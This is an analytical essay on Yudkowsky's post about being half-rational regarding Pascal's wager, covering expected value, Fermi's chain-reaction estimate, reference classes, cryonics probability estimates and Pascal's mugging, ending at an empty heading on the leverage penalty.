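# Yudkowsky's "Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse"

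## The argument of the post

Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013) on LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning and its errors. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, but the essay is about the more general question of what to do when someone describes a small chance of an enormous outcome. Yudkowsky refuses to base plans on such chances. He also thinks that people who share his refusal often understate the chance itself. He argues that someone who refuses the bet but still understates the odds does worse than someone who makes the two mistakes of understating the odds and accepting the bet anyway.

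### Expected value and the wager

The standard way to evaluate a gamble is to calculate its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $20,000. The prize contributes 0.0001 × $20,000 = $2 and the ticket costs $1, so buying one gains $1 on average. Someone who can buy a million of these tickets, each with its own draw, should buy them. Someone who can buy only one will almost certainly lose a dollar, and if they were risking a career instead, the positive average would be little comfort.

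Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, applied this arithmetic to an infinite payoff. Speaks (2014), in *Pascal's wager*, quotes his set-up, in which reason cannot settle whether God exists, a coin is spinning at the far end of an infinite distance, and everyone has to call it. A person who wagers on God stakes one finite life and stands to gain an infinitely happy one. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite value, gives an infinite expected value, so the prize outweighs what Pascal calls, in *The Wager*, "a finite number of chances of loss". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* separates three interwoven arguments in his text, the first of which compares only the outcomes. Pascal's own image is a coin toss, but his arithmetic also covers remote chances, and "Pascal's wager" has become a loose name for any case that rests on a tiny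 chance of a huge payoff.

Yudkowsky had already named two faults in the original wager in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). One is that God's existence is extremely improbable. He is applying a formal version of Occam's razor, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A god with a detailed character and wishes takes many bits to describe, and at 100 bits the probability is already below one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The other fault is that rival gods, about as improbable, would punish the same act that this one rewards. In his example, the Muslim God damns people for believing in the Christian God.

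A small probability does not by itself defeat the wager, because a minute fraction of infinity is still infinite. (Some critics, discussed in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, dispute that a rational person must give God any positive probability, and a probability of zero would defeat it.) The objection therefore depends on the rival gods, which cancel only if they balance exactly. The philosopher Alexander Pruss doubts that they do. He thinks the case for Christianity is better than the case for Islam, and where the rewards and punishments match, a difference in probability decides the bet. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a 2013 discussion thread for the older post, made a similar point without the apologetics. The mere existence of Christianity is a few bits of evidence for it, which an invented god lacks. Another commenter replied that religions are evidence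 against one another, and that most of the probability they lose goes to atheism. The response was that it doesn't matter how much probability atheism gains, since it offers no infinite reward. A passage in *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, concedes that on expected value the wager is not wrong at all.

So the two faults probably do not refute the wager for anyone who accepts infinite values. Yudkowsky did not need them to, because his point in 2009 was that neither fault lies in the size of the prize.

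### From a large payoff to a small probability

The 2009 post grew out of a lunch conversation. Yudkowsky had remarked that if physics turns out to permit an infinite future, then losing that future would outweigh every finite mistake, and someone asked whether this wasn't a form of Pascal's wager. He had heard the same question about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. In both cases, he thought, the listener heard a big payoff, recognised the shape of a famous fallacy, and filled in the rest of it from memory. He wrote out the reasoning as a chain:

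- the payoff is large;
- therefore the argument works even if the probability is tiny;
- therefore the probability is tiny;
- therefore there is no point in thinking about it.

The slip comes at the third line. "Even if the probability is tiny" is a supposition, and nobody has yet given a reason to believe it. Advocates invite the slip when they say their cause would be worth supporting even at one chance in a million. They mean to show how strong their case is, but the audience takes them to be admitting that the probability is tiny.

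Even wagers about God need not involve long odds. Rota (2016), in *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, defends a wager-style argument for a serious commitment to Christian life that applies to people who rationally give Christianity a probability of at least one half. Readers may reject that figure, but they would then be disputing the evidence for Christianity, which is what Yudkowsky wants such disputes to be about.

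Yudkowsky may overstate the case a little. People who promise thousandfold returns are wrong more often than people who promise five per cent, so a listener has some reason to think a grand claim less likely to be true. But the listener cannot go from "somewhat less likely" to "negligible" without looking at the claim itself.

### The argument of 2013

Four years later Yudkowsky turned this complaint into an argument about how errors combine. In outline:

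1. Anyone who plans a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff will almost certainly fail.
2. Sceptics often make up low probabilities, because a low enough number gets them out of an argument.
3. These habits can offset each other. If a sceptic sets a probability far too low, multiplying it by a huge payoff may still lead to the right act.
4. To give up the multiplying and keep the made-up numbers is therefore worse than to keep both.
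5. The remedy is to give up both: take the probability that the known facts suggest, and act where that probability is substantial.

The opening claim is close to a tautology, as a commenter noticed, since someone who chases a 1 in 10,000 chance is doomed 9,999 times out of 10,000. A believer in expected value can agree and place the bet anyway. Yudkowsky later gives the claim some force by pointing out that anyone who looks around will find dozens of big things with a 0.01% chance, and that panicking over each leaves no room to wait for one with a large chance. This is good practical advice, and a believer in expected value can take it too, since the likelier of two equal prizes has the higher expected value. It doesn't cover the case where no likelier prize is available.

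Yudkowsky's main example of someone inventing a low number is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at ten per cent. Yudkowsky suspects that if Fermi had foreseen a colleague calling ten per cent alarming, he would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand. Other ways of reaching a small number look more respectable. One can list many steps that must all go right and leave out the alternative routes to the same end. One can class the idea with "amazing new energy sources", or its author with people who think the fate of the world depends on them. One can also object that nobody has yet demonstrated the thing in a laboratory, though this is true of most things before they are first demonstrated. Yudkowsky insists that making things up is "no less a sin" when the invention is sceptical. That is fair, but his evidence that sceptics do this often is one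 anecdote and his memory of many bad conversations, and he allows that he may be unkind to Fermi. Enthusiasts invent numbers too, and he does not try to count which side does it more.

Yudkowsky proposes instead to take a probability at face value, using the figure that known facts and theories suggest, without a general discount for sounding absurd or grandiose. His example of a question still open in 2013 is molecular nanotechnology, which means building machines molecule by molecule. He argues that present physics implies it should work, and that if it fails, physicists will have learned something new. He sees no reason for its champion, the engineer Eric Drexler, to lower the estimate out of politeness.

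### Is half a correction worse than none?

That depends on how often the talking-down is a mistake. The three kinds of case below all assume payoffs so large that multiplying them by their probabilities always favours action.

| Reasoner | Looks likely, and is | Looks likely, but is not | Looks unlikely, and is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks the odds down, then multiplies | acts | acts | acts |
| Talks the odds down, refuses tiny chances | ignores | ignores | ignores |
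| Takes face value, refuses tiny chances | acts | acts | ignores |

The half-corrected reasoner in the middle row fails badly in the first column and does fine in the other two. In a world where most catastrophes that seem to be looming are illusions, that reasoner has the best record of the three. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds only where the downward adjustments are mistaken often enough to matter, rather than being true of combining errors in general.

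The natural reply is that one missed catastrophe is far worse than a great deal of wasted effort. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 1,000,000 units and an attempt uses up 10. Suppose also that a danger which looks 30% likely really is that likely only some fraction *q* of the time, and is otherwise no danger at all. An attempt is then worthwhile on average when 300,000 × *q* exceeds 10, which means *q* must be above 1 in 30,000. At that threshold the overall chance of success is only 1 in 100,000. So although the result seems to favor Yudkowsky, acting on it means multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff, which he has said he will not do.

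Yudkowsky therefore cannot appeal to the size of the stakes to defend his claim without relying on the Pascalian reasoning he rejects. He needs sceptical discounts to be wrong fairly often, perhaps one time in five or ten, so that the danger remains likely even after allowing for the chance that the sceptics are right. Only past cases can show whether they are wrong that often.

### The endangered planet

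Yudkowsky tests any rule about high-stakes reasoning by asking "Does this rule screw over the planet" if the danger turns out to be real. If it does, he rejects the rule. He thinks the purpose of rationality is to find out which world one lives in, and that a rule excluding certain worlds in advance defeats that purpose. Someone who follows such a rule could face a real danger to the planet, have the means to fight it, and be permitted no line of reasoning that leads to using them.

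As it stands, the test counts only missed dangers, so a rule of believing everyone who warns of a catastrophe would pass. Suppose that of 1,000 people who sincerely report a danger to the world, one is right. A rule of believing none of them misses the real danger. A rule of believing all of them funds 999 useless campaigns, and if money and attention are limited, the real danger gets only a thousandth of each, so the planet is lost under that rule too. The test should therefore count false alarms as well, even for someone who cares only about saving the endangered planet.

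A narrower version of the test survives this objection. It rejects only rules that return "negligible" whatever the evidence. Such a rule gives the same verdict on a safe planet as on a doomed one, so the verdict carries no information about which one we are on. Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky objects to rules of this kind, which in practice prevent anyone from concluding "this is on fire and I should act". The narrower test gives no reason to discard a rule that starts from a low probability and lets good evidence raise it.

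### Reference classes and the modest agent

A reference class is a group of similar cases whose success rate is used to estimate a new case's chance of success. People who believe that the fate of the world depends on them form a class with a very low success rate. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb, belonged to it. Yudkowsky refuses to reason from this class because no member could ever show that they were an exception. Whatever evidence one member offered, the others would offer too. He adds that if everyone reasoned from this class, planets in trouble would get no help.

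He also calls the exercise a "wasted motion", meaning a thought that will turn out, if the problem does get solved, to have contributed nothing to solving it. His example is a month spent fretting about one's reference class. This criticism seems too quick, because doubts about whether to start always look idle after a success, but the person deciding does not yet know whether the project will succeed. Yudkowsky later gave this objection to a fictional opponent, who answers that the thought helps by stopping people from putting effort into projects that are unlikely to work.

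Yudkowsky argues against a clever way of staying modest while still saving the world. Everyone who seems to have found a world-sized problem would admit that they are almost certainly deluded, multiply the small remaining probability by the enormous stakes, and work on the problem anyway. Most would waste their time, but a few would be right, and across many worlds the ones in trouble would be saved. Yudkowsky's first objection is psychological. If Szilard had really believed that chain reactions were almost certainly unimportant, he would have gone off to invent better refrigerators. If he had only professed that belief without feeling it, his opinions wouldn't have matched his gut attitudes, and Yudkowsky doesn't want that mismatch in people handling nuclear weapons.

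This is shaky as a generalisation about people, since many work for years at long odds and know it. His stronger answer is to deny that heroes are "incapable in principle" of telling themselves apart from crackpots. If they can do it, even imperfectly, then the tiny probability was wrong to begin with, and nobody needs to multiply it by a large payoff to justify the work. That raises the question of how they do it.

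### The defence in 2017

*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) returns to the question in an imaginary dialogue set in 2010. A character called Eliezer is starting a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, and a masked stranger from the future says it will become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 stories on its site, with over 15 million page views. Eliezer puts the chance of a success on that scale at about 10%. Pat Modesto, who speaks for the outside view (the practice of judging a project by its reference class and ignoring its particulars), thinks 0.1% is generous. Pat discards the worst 90% of the stories, then 90% of the remainder, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. If Eliezer is in the top tenth of those, he has a 1 in 500 chance of being the best on the site, which Pat lowers to 1 in 1,000 to allow for other sites.

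Eliezer replies that the number of competitors matters only to someone who has not read their work. He has read the best of it, and he thinks that tells him more than the number could. Pat answers that the number ought to make him doubt his own eye for quality, which is about as close as they come to the root of their disagreement. Yudkowsky thinks Pat's estimate is really based on status. In his view, Pat wants to see a "hero licence", some proof that Eliezer already has the standing to try, and picks the reference class to suit. When Pat asks whether the project might be worth it even at a 0.0001% chance, Eliezer says that he never argues that way and that Pat may shoot him if he ever does. This is consistent with the 2013 position, which rejects both relying on tiny chances and the reasoning that produces such low estimates.

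The story did become the most reviewed on the site. Yudkowsky makes a good point that this success, unlike a lottery win, is evidence about the odds, because nobody was sure of them beforehand. Suppose an onlooker in 2010 was 95% confident in Pat's method, which gave a 0.1% chance of success, and 5% confident in Eliezer's estimate of 10%. After the success, they should be about 84% confident in Eliezer's figure. But this reasoning works only for people who heard the forecast in advance and would also have heard about a failure. Everyone else hears about the forecast because it succeeded, in a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote about his own success. One of his characters concedes most of this, saying that a person who learns of the forecast afterwards may never be able to trust it as much as a witness could.

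*Hero Licensing* supplements Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year, which makes a more general argument that doesn't rest on one man's record. The book argues that whether an outsider can beat the experts depends on whether anybody gains by being right. Traders who spot a mispriced Microsoft share get rich by correcting it, so an amateur should not expect to find one. A grant-maker who overlooks an important problem loses no bonus, so important problems can go neglected even when they are easy to see. The book accepts the outside view for repeated, similar tasks such as Christmas shopping, where people's past records predict better than their detailed plans. But it rejects the idea that one must judge oneself only as a member of a broad class. Many people who do not think they are dreaming are asleep. If a waking person could use only that statistic, he would have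 to assign a probability of about a third to being asleep, even with clear signs that he was awake.

### What the outside view has going for it

Pat makes some of the better arguments. Even a lottery winner had no good reason to expect to win, and a rule that rejects a million hopefuls and is wrong about one of them works rather well. The incentive theory does not fully answer this, because it shows that experts may leave gaps but not that a given amateur has found one. A reviewer of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) on the blog Bayesian Investor draws the obvious conclusion that people who claim to detect such failures ought to have decent evidence of above-average skill in the relevant area, and he thinks many readers can meet that standard. He also suspects that Yudkowsky is too confident that he understands the people he argues with about reference classes.

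A purer argument for modesty involves no crackpots. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog essay, starts with two people who are exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as each other, and who began from the same assumptions. If they disagree, at least one has made a mistake, and neither has any special reason to think it was the other. Fermi and Szilard were fairly close to this case, since both were able physicists looking at the same new phenomenon.

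The best reply to the charge that reference classes are inescapable is that a sensible forecaster starts with them and then adjusts for the evidence. If one in 10,000 people who believe the world depends on them is right, then evidence that is ten times as common among those who are right as among the deluded, perhaps a doctorate in the relevant science, raises the chance to about 1 in 1,000. Evidence that is a thousand times as common raises it to about 1 in 11, and at that point Yudkowsky himself would pay attention. The evidence therefore has to be very strong, and sincerity doesn't help because the deluded are sincere too. A calculation that hostile experts can check and fail to refute might be strong enough.

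This brings the two sides closer than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky wants Szilard to follow the physics without apologising for it, and someone taking the outside view can accept that if the physics was strong enough to show to others. They still disagree about how strong it was at the time. One commenter on the 2013 post guessed that caution like Fermi's had been right at least nine times out of ten in the history of physics, and could not see, without hindsight, that Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was too low.

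## Fission, flight and cryonics as tests of the argument

Yudkowsky builds his case on a conversation at Columbia University in New York. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus in two, and news of this process, fission, reached American physicists in January. Szilard wanted them to keep their work on it secret from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi, a professor at Columbia, to suggest this to Fermi, and Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi then went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons, in which case a chain reaction might be possible. When Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and that a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia would get him excited.

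Yudkowsky quotes the exchange from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and it goes back to the recollections of Szilard, who was a party to the argument. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, date it to around 1 February 1939 and present "Nuts!" as Fermi's answer to the proposal for secrecy. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a retelling on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits that detail, and in it Rabi simply asks whether chain reactions are real. A physicist could think a chain reaction quite possible and still think it nuts to stop publishing, so Fermi's ten per cent estimate is better evidence of his view of the physics than "Nuts!" is.

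### What physicists knew in February 1939

A chain reaction needs each fission to cause at least one more. A physicist interviewed for Web of Stories explains that if one neutron goes in and two come out, those two can release four, then eight, then sixteen, reaching about a million after twenty steps. He adds that at the end of January 1939, nobody knew whether fission released the extra neutrons at all.

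There was a decent argument that fission released neutrons. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than medium-weight ones, so the two fragments of a uranium nucleus start with a surplus. Szilard later recalled seeing at once that they must emit some of it. Robert Oppenheimer, in Berkeley, had first "proved" that fission was impossible, but Badash and colleagues report that within minutes of seeing the evidence for it, he suggested that neutrons should accompany it.

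The fragments did not have to emit their surplus neutrons, though. As a commenter on *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* pointed out, a neutron inside a fragment can instead turn into a proton (beta decay), which releases nothing that could split another nucleus. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Fermi had taken the idea of a chain reaction seriously enough to estimate how large a hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. He then decided that fission probably released too few neutrons to keep a reaction going.

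Within weeks, in March, teams in Paris and New York detected the neutrons. By April the Paris team had estimated 3.5 per fission and the New York team about 2; the true value is about 2.5. These estimates did not establish whether a chain reaction was possible, because some neutrons escape through the surface and others are absorbed by impurities or by uranium nuclei that do not split. Weart writes that the New York figure made a chain reaction look only barely possible. Fermi's team did not achieve one until 2 December 1942.

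Yudkowsky claimed in 2013 that no physical reason favoured a figure as low as ten per cent, because a working chain reaction was the default projection from what physicists already knew. This is too strong for 1 February 1939, when nobody had measured a quantity on which the projection depended. He also suggested that it would have helped Fermi to follow a rule of noticing that an impossible chain reaction would imply some new physical fact. This rule favours neither answer because, as a commenter replied, a possible chain reaction would also imply new facts, namely how many neutrons each isotope gives off.

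Ten per cent may still have been too low. Szilard and Oppenheimer inferred the neutrons from the same evidence, and thirty or fifty per cent would have been at least as easy to defend. But Yudkowsky also credits Rabi with a higher estimate, which nothing in Szilard's account supports. Rabi objected to the word "remote" but did not dispute the figure.

### The argument over isotopes

Commenters also objected that very few kinds of nuclei can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238. Fast neutrons can split it, but they slow down before they have split enough nuclei, and uranium-238 then tends to absorb them without splitting. The chain reaction depends on the other 0.7%, uranium-235, which has a half-life of 700 million years. That is about 350 times the half-life of the next longest-lived isotope that one commenter thought could be made into a bomb. On a somewhat older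 Earth, more of the uranium-235 would have decayed, and physicists might have discovered fission in the laboratory but had no practical way to build a weapon.

Yudkowsky first responded by asking why these clever arguments had not matched reality. Chain reactions are possible, he said, so people who looked for reasons to have doubted them were training themselves to be confident of falsehoods. This has some merit as advice about learning from mistakes, but it fails as a test of an estimate. By the same standard, anyone who gave a die a one in six chance of landing on a six was wrong whenever it did. One commenter raised much the same objection.

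Yudkowsky answered a different objection well. Some commenters suggested that if chain reactions could happen, ordinary matter would have blown up long ago. Eminent physicists had thought so too. Badash and colleagues quote Rutherford assuring a friend that atomic disintegration, if feasible, should already have happened on a planet as old as Earth. Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, took the survival of uranium ore as a sign that there were too few neutrons for a chain reaction. Yudkowsky replied that materials that blow up on their own had already done so, and that engineers would look for ones that needed a little help. Fermi's reactor provided that help by using purified uranium stacked in graphite, which slowed the neutrons.

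Soon afterwards Yudkowsky conceded the main point. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013) he accepted that every route to nuclear weapons may have depended on uranium-235, including the plutonium route, since the Americans made plutonium in uranium reactors. He wrote that Fermi's ten per cent "may have actually been justifiable", though he could not see why it should be ten rather than two or fifty. He could think of only one other case in which a scientist had been wrongly pessimistic for good reasons, Lord Kelvin's underestimate of the age of the Sun, and he asked readers for more.

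The scarcity of usable isotopes is an odd ground for the concession. It shows how easily the world might have turned out otherwise, but Fermi can hardly have had it in mind on 1 February 1939, since Niels Bohr proposed the special role of uranium-235 only later that month. The missing neutron measurement is the better defence of Fermi, because it was a reason he had at the time.

### What Fermi did with his ten per cent

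Fermi's conduct doesn't fit well with Yudkowsky's suspicion that he picked a number to get out of an argument. Fermi had refused to keep secrets, but he was already doing experiments to find out whether the danger was real, as Szilard mentioned in a letter to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February. In March, with the neutrons now confirmed, Fermi disliked secrecy as much as ever but agreed to delay publication if the majority wanted it. The arrangement collapsed when Joliot's team published.

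The consequences of that collapse bear on Rabi's remark about pneumonia. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, the French paper on how many neutrons fission releases led several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. German officials met within a week of its publication and decided to secure the country's uranium. Fermi and Bohr had doubted that secrecy could hold, and they may have been right. But delaying a few papers would have done little harm compared with the risk, so it was worth trying at ten per cent.

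So Rabi's reasoning holds up better than the lesson Yudkowsky drew from it. Yudkowsky argued that the story showed Fermi's number was too low, and denied that it showed the wisdom of multiplying a modest probability by a large impact. The number is defensible, though, and multiplying gives sensible advice. Yudkowsky's refusal to chase tiny chances is unaffected, because ten per cent is not tiny. But he is left without a historical example of the failure he warns about, and had to imagine a Fermi who put the chance at one in ten thousand and dismissed it.

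### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The essay uses fission as an example because fission worked. Michael Aird, who checked this and similar stories in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), points out that Fermi may have been well calibrated, so that about one in ten of the things he gave a ten per cent chance came true, and fission was one of them. Nobody can tell without a fair sample of his other forecasts.

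The strength of the evidence from a forecast depends on how the forecast was selected. Suppose events Fermi called ten per cent likely happened either 10% of the time or 50% of the time. If someone picks one of these events at random and it happened, that favours the higher rate by five to one. If someone searches for one that happened, they will probably find it under either rate, so finding it favours neither. Aird makes the same point about expert forecasts generally, arguing that a handful of famous blunders is nearly as likely to turn up if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time.

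A reader of Aird's essay objected that this is too lenient on the experts. If a scientist privately estimates a ten per cent chance but tells the public that the possibility is "remote", the public will prepare as though the chance were zero. The complaint is fair and close to Rabi's, but it is about how experts talk, not how low their estimates are.

Szilard's record gives a slightly fairer sample. He had been looking for a chain reaction since 1933. He took Rutherford a scheme that used protons and lithium, and Rutherford threw him out of the office. He hoped beryllium would work, then indium, and in the last days of 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent because indium had failed too. Weart notes that British physicists correctly thought the mechanisms Szilard was considering in the mid-1930s were unworkable. Counting all four proposals, the sceptics were right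 three times and wrong once.

One miss in four is well within the range Yudkowsky needs for dismissing such warnings to count as a serious mistake. But the sample is only four cases, all from the career of a man people remember because the last one succeeded. Commenters on the 2013 post asked for examples from the other side and were given missile defence with beam weapons, bombs made from an excited form of hafnium, and fusion power, which had been forecast as thirty years away for decades. A defender of fusion replied that the forecasts had assumed funding that never arrived. No one in the discussion had anything like a complete list of serious warnings and their outcomes.

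### Wright's fifty years and Drexler's machines

In the 2013 post, Yudkowsky also claims that Fermi said nuclear energy was fifty years off, about two years before Fermi built the first reactor. Yudkowsky returned to the remark in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* and admitted that he had neglected to keep the citation. Without a citation, the remark should not be treated as evidence.

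The same essay adds an aviation example that is not in the 2013 post. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. The story comes from Wright himself, who said in a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France that he had told Orville "men would not fly for 50 years". Toby Ord quotes the speech in *The Precipice*. Aird suggests that Wright may have embellished the story for his audience, misremembered it, or only been venting his frustration at the time. The remark was private, and the story makes his achievement look more impressive.

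If Wright did mean it, the example also counts against Yudkowsky's guess that a doubtful Szilard would have turned to refrigerators, because Wright apparently thought flight was half a century away and kept building aircraft anyway.

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay uses these stories to support a more modest claim, and they support it better. He argues that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that this feels much the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. He acknowledges that many people also said flight was decades away when it was. On this reading, a confident "not for decades" is weak evidence about timing, which is as much a reason to distrust very high estimates as very low ones.

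Molecular nanotechnology was supposed to test the argument without hindsight, since it had not yet been shown to work. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that Drexler "will not have been randomly lucky when it turns out to work". A critic who defended Fermi thought nanotechnology was a stronger example than fission because it seemed to follow more directly from known physics. Another commenter, who said he had worked in the field, thought the proposed machines had unsolved energy supply problems and would never do most of what people imagined.

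More than thirteen years later the question is still open. Chemists can make molecules that work as simple motors and switches, but nobody is publicly known to have built the general-purpose molecular assemblers that Drexler described. Yudkowsky set no date and claimed only that physics permits the machines, so the delay doesn't refute him. But it does show that a face-value probability may be of little use to someone who has to plan. Knowing that physics allowed it was enough for fission because the missing measurement took six weeks, whereas the same knowledge about nanotechnology has brought us little closer to knowing when the machines could be built or at what cost.

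### Multiplying out cryonics

Cryonics came up in the comments, when someone asked whether the usual case for signing up wasn't a tiny chance multiplied by a huge benefit. A commenter who had signed up replied with his own figures. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones do:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Preserving the brain's information is enough to preserve the mind | 0.95 |
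| Freezing preserves that information | 0.8 |
| A future society can recover it at reasonable cost | 0.3 |
| The body stays frozen and someone chooses to revive it | 0.2 |

The product is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0456, or about 4.6%. He meant each figure as a minimum. He thought the bet was worth making at $20 a month, but at ten times that price he would have waited until he was richer. Even if one disputes the inputs, this is an ordinary calculation about an unlikely outcome.

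The inputs are easy to dispute. Another commenter noticed that the estimate omits the chance that the customer dies in a way that leaves a brain worth freezing. Someone who had looked up the statistics for his own age group said that over half of deaths were sudden or destructive, falling to about 15% for people aged 45 to 54. Adding this step with a probability of 0.5 cuts the total to 2.3%, and a probability of 0.85 cuts it to 3.9%.

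The 0.8 for freezing drew the most criticism. A biology graduate thought that memory depends partly on the states of proteins inside cells, which freezing would disrupt. More recent evidence falls between the two positions. In a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, about 70% agreed that the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections mainly maintain long-term memories. Their median estimate of the chance that such memories could in principle be extracted from a static snapshot of a brain's structure was around 40%. Replacing 0.8 with 0.4 halves the original total to 2.3%, and including the 0.5 for a suitable death lowers it to about 1.1%. That is probably still generous, because the neuroscientists were judging what is possible in theory, not what happens to a patient who dies hours away from the equipment. Even so, 1.1% is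 over a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 that Yudkowsky calls hopeless.

### Steps and routes

The cryonics list gives no alternative routes to revival, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about such estimates. The essayist Gwern shows why alternatives matter with the example of the Manhattan Project, which pursued several methods in parallel because the project would fail only if all of them did. For independent routes, the chance that at least one works is one minus the product of their chances of failure. With three such routes to revival, each as likely as the one above, that chance is 1 − (1 − 0.0456)<sup>3</sup>, or about 13%. With fifty, it would be about 90%.

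Real routes are seldom independent. Suppose three different technologies might each recover the information from a frozen brain, each with a chance of 0.3, but all of them need the first, second and fourth steps in the table. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%, and multiplying by the shared steps gives 10%. Each additional technology helps less, and even if success at that step were certain, the total would be only 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 15.2%. The Manhattan Project's two routes to a bomb, uranium-235 and plutonium, also shared a step, because the reactors that made the plutonium ran on uranium-235.

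When a commenter asked for alternatives, Yudkowsky could think of a new company taking over abandoned bodies, or a society that revived people despite the expense. He could also imagine happy futures in which nobody had needed freezing, but those are no reason to sign up for cryonics.

Psychologists have found an error that counts against Yudkowsky's complaint. In a 1973 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made well known the following year, people chose between bets on drawing marbles from bags, replacing the marble after each draw. Most chose to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red rather than once from a bag that was half red. The seven draws have the worse odds, since 0.9<sup>7</sup> is 48%. So people tend to overrate plans in which many things must go right, and writing out the steps and multiplying their probabilities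 is a good way to correct this.

But most people also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. They underrated the event that could happen in several ways. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps to an outcome, but never lists the other routes to it, makes the kind of half-correction Yudkowsky has in mind, fixing one natural error and keeping the other.

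Multiplying probabilities can also introduce error. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%. Someone who lowers each estimate to 80%, out of caution or because they forget to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, gets 11%. Yudkowsky says that many of the steps in such lists seem to him much more likely than the estimates given. Over ten steps, modest disagreements about each one are enough to explain a large disagreement about the total.

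Yudkowsky is less fair to one step he gives his imaginary Fermi, that "our own efforts actually made a difference". He treats it as an example of the unnecessary steps that lower a probability estimate, but in Szilard's case it was the weakest step. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's findings, Szilard's patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German project, but that project was far behind for other reasons. The letter to President Roosevelt that he arranged with Einstein led to a government committee, but the committee does not appear to be why the American programme later sped up. Szilard was right about the chain reaction, but it is still hard to say how much difference that made.

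## When a probability is too small to act on

Rabi thought a ten per cent chance was large enough to get excited about. The chances Yudkowsky refuses to act on are much smaller. Part of his reason dates from 2007, six years before the post, when he noticed that expected value, combined with a standard way of assigning probabilities, stops giving usable answers if payoffs can be arbitrarily large.

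### The mugger

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" (the computer simulation we supposedly live in) to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, three to the power of three to the power of three and so on, about 7.6 trillion levels high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is much larger still.

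The stranger is surely lying, but the formal version of Occam's razor, which lowers a story's probability for every bit needed to describe it, cannot make his story improbable enough to offset the number of victims. A short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so describing the number takes few bits. If adding an arrow takes ten more bits, the probability falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the number of victims rises by a factor too large to write out.

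The same problem arises in choices that have nothing to do with muggers. An expected value converges only if the later terms in the sum shrink fast enough. If there is one hypothesis of each length, and the hypothesis that takes *n* bits has probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup> and puts 3<sup>*n*</sup> lives at stake, the terms are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and keep growing. The sum doesn't converge, so it can't rank one act above another.

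One objection is that the stranger may be as likely to kill those people if he is paid as if he isn't, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky answered that they would have to cancel exactly, because any difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, still outweighs everything else. He also considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but then one should suspect that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since that would take less computation. He ended the post without a solution.

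Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story for a philosophy journal with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal tomorrow with interest. When he promises 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal sensibly replies that he believes this even less than the smaller promise. Pascal later gives up that defence by putting the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, for an expected gain of 100 days. Pascal hands over the wallet because it is worth only one day to him.

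Yudkowsky later objected that this version misses the problem, because he would happily put the probability that a random stranger has magic powers below 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>. The mugger's 1,000 quadrillion is 10<sup>18</sup>, so at that probability Pascal would at best break even. But a mugger who hears the probability first can always raise his offer, so Pascal is safe only if the probability he assigns falls at least as fast as the offer grows.

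### The leverage penalty

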